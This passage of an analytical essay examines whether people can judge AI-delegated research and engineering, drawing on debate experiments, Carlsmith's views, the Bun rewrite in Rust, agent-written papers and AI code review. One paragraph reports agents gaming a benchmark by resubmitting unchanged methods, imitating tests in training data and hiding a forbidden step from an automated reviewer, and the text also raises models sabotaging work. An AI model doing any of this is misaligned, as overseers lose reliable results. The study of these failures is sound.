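None of these experiments had people judge work that takes years of training to assess while giving them all the evidence and debaters trained to win. Such a test would need questions with independently established answers, such as scans where surgery later confirmed the diagnosis, bridge designs with a known fault, or proofs with a known gap. The judges would be educated people from other fields, randomly assigned to judge alone, with one adviser, with a critic, with two debaters, or one step at a time. Every group would get the same amount of time. Specialists would answer the same questions so that researchers could measure how far each group fell short of them.

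The AI systems would first have to train against judges of this kind, because systems without that training may never try the tricks that matter. The researchers would also count how often judges rejected good work because of a false alarm.

Researchers would need about 150 judges in each group to reliably detect a rise from 60% to 75%, if each judged one case. They would need about 1,250 in each to tell whether help closes half the gap or only a third.

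The most useful comparison would add specialists who see the same cases without one decisive document, so that they lack a fact rather than the skill the outsiders lack. If debate closed most of the gap for the specialists but little of it for the outsiders, the earlier successes with hidden stories would be almost no evidence about whether debate helps delegators judge work they don't understand. If it closed about as much for both, Wentworth would have to explain why people who can't read a scan can still judge an argument about one.

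## Whether research and engineering can be handed to AI systems

Companies are already handing research and programming to AI systems without such a test. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to fail without noticing, because they can't tell good work from a convincing imitation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He thinks people can judge some kinds of alignment research well enough to start, and that AI systems doing that research can then help people judge the rest.

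### Research that an experiment can check

Carlsmith argues that if AI systems take over most of the work of making AI more capable, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up. He therefore wants AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such systems can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself be one.

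Like Wei, Carlsmith thinks work is easier to automate if people can check it. In some fields they only have to watch a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In ordinary science they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment is well designed, but they can also run another experiment or check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks scientists have a good record of reaching agreement this way. He calls research conceptual if people can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy and speculation about the far future, and he thinks their record there is much weaker.

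Einstein's theory of relativity is not conceptual in this sense, because it made predictions that astronomers could test. But Carlsmith counts the early papers on debate and iterated amplification as conceptual, because nobody could test their proposals when they appeared. An overall argument that a new AI system is safe is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of the risk.

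Much alignment research is experimental. For example, researchers measure how often a model cheats, change its training and measure again. Carlsmith expects people to judge such work about as well as they judge biology or physics, and he is cautiously optimistic that this will be enough to build automated researchers. These could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods such as debate, and on ways to tell what a model is doing from its internal workings. People would use the improved methods to judge conceptual work.

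That last step is the weakest. Carlsmith concedes that oversight experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where researchers have few agreed answers to score a judge against. They can test a method in other fields and hope the results carry over. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 85% on physics questions with known answers, and a company then uses it to assess an argument that its next model has no dangerous aims. Nobody can say whether the judges are still right 85% of the time, and whether the physics result carries over is itself a conceptual question. Judging the AI system instead of its work has the same problem, because people have to use its behavior on questions they can check to predict its behavior on questions they can't.

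Carlsmith shares some of Wentworth's doubts. He doesn't expect a giant team of ordinary online workers to be able to evaluate new string theory, even if they divide the task and listen to AI systems debate it. But the people judging AI work in his plan would only have to assess work at the level of the best human experts, and experts already assess one another. Experts usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying, but they may not have such evidence about a model. They also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. If a model might be sabotaging its work on purpose, Carlsmith would prefer another plan, and would otherwise start with research that people can check very robustly.

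### A million lines in eleven days

Translating a working program into another language is about the easiest large engineering job to check. Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its authors wrote it mostly in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory when the program has finished with it, and many of Bun's bugs came from releasing memory twice or using it after release. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most code with these mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig. In May 2026 he had copies of Claude do it in 11 days. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.)

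The old version of Bun served as the specification, because the new one had to behave the same way. Its tests made a million checks and worked whatever language Bun was written in. The work was also already divided, since each of the 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file and the existing files fitted together. Few people who delegate work start with a ready-made specification or a ready-made way to divide the work.

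Rust code must also specify which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory. The Zig files didn't include this information, and an agent often couldn't work it out from one file. So before the translation began, Sumner had agents trace the memory through the whole program and record their findings in a table that every translator could read. He also spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide and tried the procedure on three files.

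The first full run still went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some of them ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. In one of Sumner's examples, the reviewer saw only the changed lines and was told to assume they were wrong. The code asked a library to close a channel between two programs, then immediately freed the memory the channel used. Because the library finishes closing the channel a moment later, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. Knowledge of how the library behaves let the reviewer catch the fault from a few lines. The reviewer could hardly have noticed from those lines that a feature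 was missing elsewhere, which the tests were more likely to expose.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who heads the Zig project, asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch faults in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old ones. Rust's compiler catches many of the memory faults that the tests missed, which partly answers the objection. But the compiler can't track memory into a library written in another language, which is why it accepted the faulty code in Sumner's example. The tests are also better at showing that the new program behaves like the old one than at showing that either is free of faults. Kelley's objection still holds for any behaviour that neither the tests nor the compiler covers.

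On 19 July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Users would soon notice frequent crashes, but might miss rare faults and security holes.

Sumner also knew the work he was delegating. He had written the first version of Bun and once translated part of another program by hand. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and reading their output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code.

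### Two papers and the people who knew better

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder job, with no old program to match. The agents had to answer the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and rented processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

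The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The personas paper relied on a few hand-picked traits and a measure that might have been circular. The other agent tried six statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that looking inside the model gave no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" and thought much of the work repeated earlier research. Both papers were very hard to read, even after the agents had rewritten them to be clearer.

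The graders had worked on the same questions for months. Their objections give some idea of how much a less informed judge would have noticed.

| Objection | Who could probably have raised it |
|---|---|
| The writing hides the main result | Any careful reader |
| Six failed attempts do not show that nothing works | Someone trained in research methods |
| The agent picked convenient traits and data | Someone trained in research methods |
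| Earlier papers had already done much of this | Someone who knows the field |
| The result does not matter much even if it is true | Someone who knows the field |

Even the first objection is harder for outsiders to make, because they may blame their own ignorance when they can't follow a paper. Some other faults were obvious. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. The agents could have corrected these faults in minutes without making the research any stronger.

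An outsider could also have asked an AI reviewer. The agents' own reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, recommended rejection in every one of about fifteen rounds and named most of the faults that the graders later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An outsider would have had to choose between the two reviewers without knowing which to believe. The strict one may not have been a good judge either, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right to reject them.

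The graders noticed these failures, unlike the ones Wentworth predicts. But few delegators will have judges who know so much. The questions were experimental, which is the kind of research Carlsmith hopes to automate first, and the graders' confidence in their verdicts supports his claim that people can judge such work. However, Kirgis and colleagues say grading in this depth takes experts days, which is far too slow for training a model on thousands of attempts.

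Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Several of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same faults. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers. The agents gave up more exciting claims when their data did not support them, whereas a less honest agent might have written a paper that was harder to reject.

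### Ten faults that already had a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got much better results from agents using the same model. They chose ten widely studied faults, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or revealing private information, that researchers could measure with public benchmarks. They also selected and checked the benchmarks. The agents had to find a training method that reduced one fault in a small model without making the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

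On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores (for three scores, the cube root of their product), so an agent couldn't do well by mastering one benchmark and ignoring another. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero.

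The leading method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they improved almost every result when another AI system probed the trained models in conversation. When the researchers gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

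The agents were also compared with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would still score about 5 points above the average.

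Some agents deliberately tried to exploit chance. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, the monitor used the same model as the agents, and its count doesn't show how much cheating it missed.

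In a separate test, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. People contributed most to this project by deciding which faults to work on and how to score them. Wentworth doubts that people can delegate that part of alignment research, and Chen and colleagues did not try to.

### Twice the output with less review

Most software work has neither an old program to match nor a set of benchmarks, so colleagues have to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose head of technology had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers credit AI with only part of the increase, cautiously estimating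 that a developer's own use of AI raised output by about 46%.

The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of changes to about 84%. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on about 65 of those, up from 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

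The share of changes the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The revert rate, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one, fell slightly.

Developers revert a change when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of fixing it. If lighter review had let through many glaring faults, they would probably have reverted more changes. A flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Like the zero rate that the contractors in Lisbon would have had in January, it is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, or about code that will be hard to change in two years.

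Bug fixes are harder to interpret. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. Developers may have been fixing old bugs or new ones, and the company's data don't show which. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code, which is mildly reassuring.

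Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that merging changes without review is uncommon. Projects that do so skip review for 69% of the tests that AI agents write, but for only 25% of their bug fixes. They seem to choose by how risky a change looks. That is sensible for any single test, but developers rely on tests to judge everything else. If an agent misunderstands what a program should do, it can write the same mistake into both the program and its test, and the test will pass.

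### An AI system that teaches its judge

A delegator who can't judge a piece of work could ask the AI system to explain it, as Kosoy suggested, or to teach them the field. If this works, people could follow Wentworth's advice to learn more, and it wouldn't take years of study.

The explanations in these studies did not always help. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not make their papers clear even to people who knew the subject. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so it could not invent a better story afterwards. A monitor rejected the paper if it did not match the code. This makes the work much easier to inspect, but methods won on their benchmark results, so the study is no evidence that reading the papers helped people judge the methods. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a single AI adviser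 did not improve people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific subjects, but it gave only three turns of advice, far less than a course of lessons.

A lesson can also make a judge more confident without making them much more accurate. Suppose a manager has to assess 100 proposals. She feels sure about 50 and is right about 35 of those, and she sends the other 50 to a specialist who is right 90% of the time. Together they get 80 right. An AI system then teaches her the basics, which raises the share of all the proposals she would judge correctly on her own from 60% to about 63%. But she now feels sure about 95 of them and sends only five to the specialist, so the total falls to about 64 even though her own judgement has improved.

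Researchers could measure this by having people judge new work with known faults before and after the lessons, and recording how sure they were each time. Ideally, the teacher should be a different system from the worker, because a worker explaining its own answer can leave out whatever counts against it. A teacher that doesn't know what its pupil will judge can't tailor the lesson this way. A general lesson about time zones might have prompted the music school's owner to try a January booking from Berlin. But if the teacher is a copy of the worker's model, it may have the same blind spots. A textbook can supply a lesson on time zones, but experts still disagree about what someone would need to learn to judge a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

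### Where the standard came from

The delegators in these cases knew a lot about the work, but they differed in what they could test.

| Case | What the judges knew | What they could test |
|---|---|---|
| Bun (Sumner) | He had created the program | Whether the new program passed the old one's tests |
| Ten model faults (Chen and colleagues) | They knew the faults and chose the benchmarks | Scores on several benchmarks, including a hidden one |
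| Company software (He and colleagues) | Reviewers worked at the same company | Whether colleagues accepted a change or later reversed it |
| Two research papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Graders had studied the same questions for months | Only individual experiments, not whether the paper answered the question |

The port and the model-training project were the clearest successes. In both, somebody had defined a good result before the agents began, and a computer could check results against that definition thousands of times without an expert. The recent mathematical manuscripts with complete Lean proofs have a similar advantage. The agents writing research papers had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer, and they accepted answers that weren't good enough.

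A single standard would probably not have been enough. METR's reviews of AI-written patches found many that passed their tests but weren't acceptable. Sumner had a compiler and adversarial reviewers as well as tests, and Chen and colleagues had several benchmarks, a hidden one and conversational audits. Mistakes were also easy to undo. An agent could discard a bad training method after half an hour, and Sumner could have abandoned the port and kept the old program. By contrast, a company that releases a dangerous model may not be able to take it back.

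These successes suggest that a delegator doesn't have to understand every piece of the work, since Sumner can hardly have read a million lines in 11 days. But everyone in charge knew the field, so the successes don't show that someone without that knowledge would have managed. Someone who had never written software could have run Bun's tests, but might not have thought to trace the memory first or known what to change when the agents began overwriting one another's work.

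For alignment, the hardest part may be finding the faults that need a benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have no benchmark to improve against if a fault is new or was too rare to measure in earlier models. They suggest training a model to forecast such faults, using each past generation of AI systems to predict what went wrong in the next. Researchers could check those forecasts against what happened. They could not do this for a fault that first appears in a far more capable system, so someone would have to decide whether to believe the forecast before building the system.
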